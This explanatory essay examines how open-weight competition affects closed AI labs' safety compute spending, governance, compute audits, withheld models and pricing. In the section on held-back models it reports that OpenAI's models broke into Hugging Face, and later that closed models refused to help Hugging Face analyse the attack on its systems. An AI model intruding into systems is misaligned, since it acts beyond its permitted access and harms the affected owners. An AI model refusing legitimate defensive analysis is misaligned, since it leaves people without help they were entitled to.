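Open-weight competition could reduce the revenue a lab gives up when it moves computing power from customers to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that has already committed to a stock of computing power and divides it among customers, safety research and research on new abilities. Extra safety work has to take computing power from one of the other two. In the baseline version, taking it from customers early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with, though these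 numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The lab has to pay for its chips however it uses them, so moving them from customers to safety research costs it only the revenue they would have earned. In the earlier example, that revenue was $10 for a million tokens, and it falls to $7 after an open-weight release lowers the lab's price.

This works only while the lab has chips it can't return and enough cash to pay for them. Anthropic is in that position for now. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its listing. The $600 million it lost to price cuts in the third quarter is less than 0.5% of that cash. A shortage of money would be a poor excuse for cutting safety work in 2026, though Anthropic's roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power could change that within a few years.

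### Listing documents and safety indexes

Anthropic's listing documents give more detail about who decides on safety spending than about the amount. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little on the risks to people other than investors. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects, but that duty doesn't set a minimum safety budget.

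Outside shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to cut safety spending, however. A company owned by Anthropic's co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors. Shareholders who object can sell their shares, which would lower the price, but they can't vote Anthropic's leaders out. Whether Anthropic protects its safety budget from competition therefore depends mainly on its founders and the trust.

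Independent safety indexes can't substitute for the missing spending figures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, raised OpenAI's overall grade from D+ in December 2024 to C in July 2025. R1's release and the report of shortened testing both came between those two grades. However, the institute changed its method between the two editions. It also grades published policies, governance and transparency along with testing, so a lab can improve its grade by disclosing more even while it tests for fewer days.

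Labs could produce better figures by logging every job on their chips, classifying it and publishing the totals for auditors to check, as Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their two illustrations, a lab that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its computing power to make models more capable, and one that is slowing down uses 20%. They estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if a lab tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, an audit would easily detect a change from 66% to 20%, but it could miss a lab ending a safety programme as small as the one in the table above.

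### Models held back

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026, when closed labs should have been rushing if open-weight competition forced them to. In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to launch. It also put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI said it did so because its models had broken into Hugging Face and because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. It doesn't mention competitors in the announcement, and admits that the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

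According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to pause. Both companies had been facing Kimi K3 for the same few weeks, so K3 can't explain why only OpenAI paused, but the break-in can, since it involved OpenAI's models.

In November, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a recent model so it could improve security. About a month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

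Anthropic had also held back an earlier model, Mythos, sharing it only with selected partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*). A staged release like this achieves less when open-weight models catch up sooner. With open-weight models about six months behind on hacking, partners have roughly that long to fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them. If the lag were two months and a lab held its model back for three, an equivalent model would already be public when the lab released its own. A shorter lag gives labs less reason to wait, unless they share the model with defenders sooner.

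Open weights can also increase the share of profit a lab loses by holding a model back. In the price-ceiling example, a lab that withholds its upgraded model loses a third of its possible profit if the best open model is worth $5, half if it is worth $8, and all of it if it is worth $12.

Closed labs may soon face this choice. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some think the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us", but added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

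*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees fear executives will put profit before safety. It also reports that industry insiders told Axios in September that the race between labs, companies and countries might be impossible to reconcile with safety. The most immediate pressure to put profit first still comes from closed competitors, because each lab knows that the other has strong unreleased models. But if both held their best models back for a year, open-weight developers might catch up with everything the two labs sell. An agreement between closed labs alone would then become more expensive for them every month.

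### Whether safety helps closed labs charge more

Closed labs would have a commercial reason to protect their safety budgets if customers paid more for safer models. Customers should be willing to pay more for ordinary reliability. Suppose an open-weight agent makes one serious mistake per 1,000 tasks, a closed agent makes one per 4,000, and each mistake costs the customer $2,000. The expected cost of mistakes is $2.00 per task with the open model and $0.50 with the closed one. The customer should therefore be willing to pay up to $1.50 more per task for the closed model, which is a lot when the tokens for a task cost a few dollars.

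Safeguards against misuse are harder to sell, because they mostly protect people other than the customer and sometimes hinder the customer's own work. When closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its systems, it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Anthropic's refusal to remove some of its safeguards also led to its dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

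Open-weight models are more reliable in one way, because nobody can switch off a customer's copy. In June 2026, an export-control order forced Anthropic to turn off Fable and Mythos. The next day, the open-weight developer Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 and cited the order as proof that customers can't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%, The Next Web reports.

It isn't clear whether investors reward safety. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reported in June that the industry expected Anthropic's listing to show whether safety measures raise or lower a company's value. A single share price can't show this, because it also reflects revenue, growth and everything else about the company. PitchBook's Rolfes (2026) rated Anthropic well above OpenAI before the listing and attributed much of the difference to the strength of Anthropic's business. A more direct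 test would be to offer the same customers two versions of a model that differ only in their safeguards and measure how much more they would pay for the safer one.
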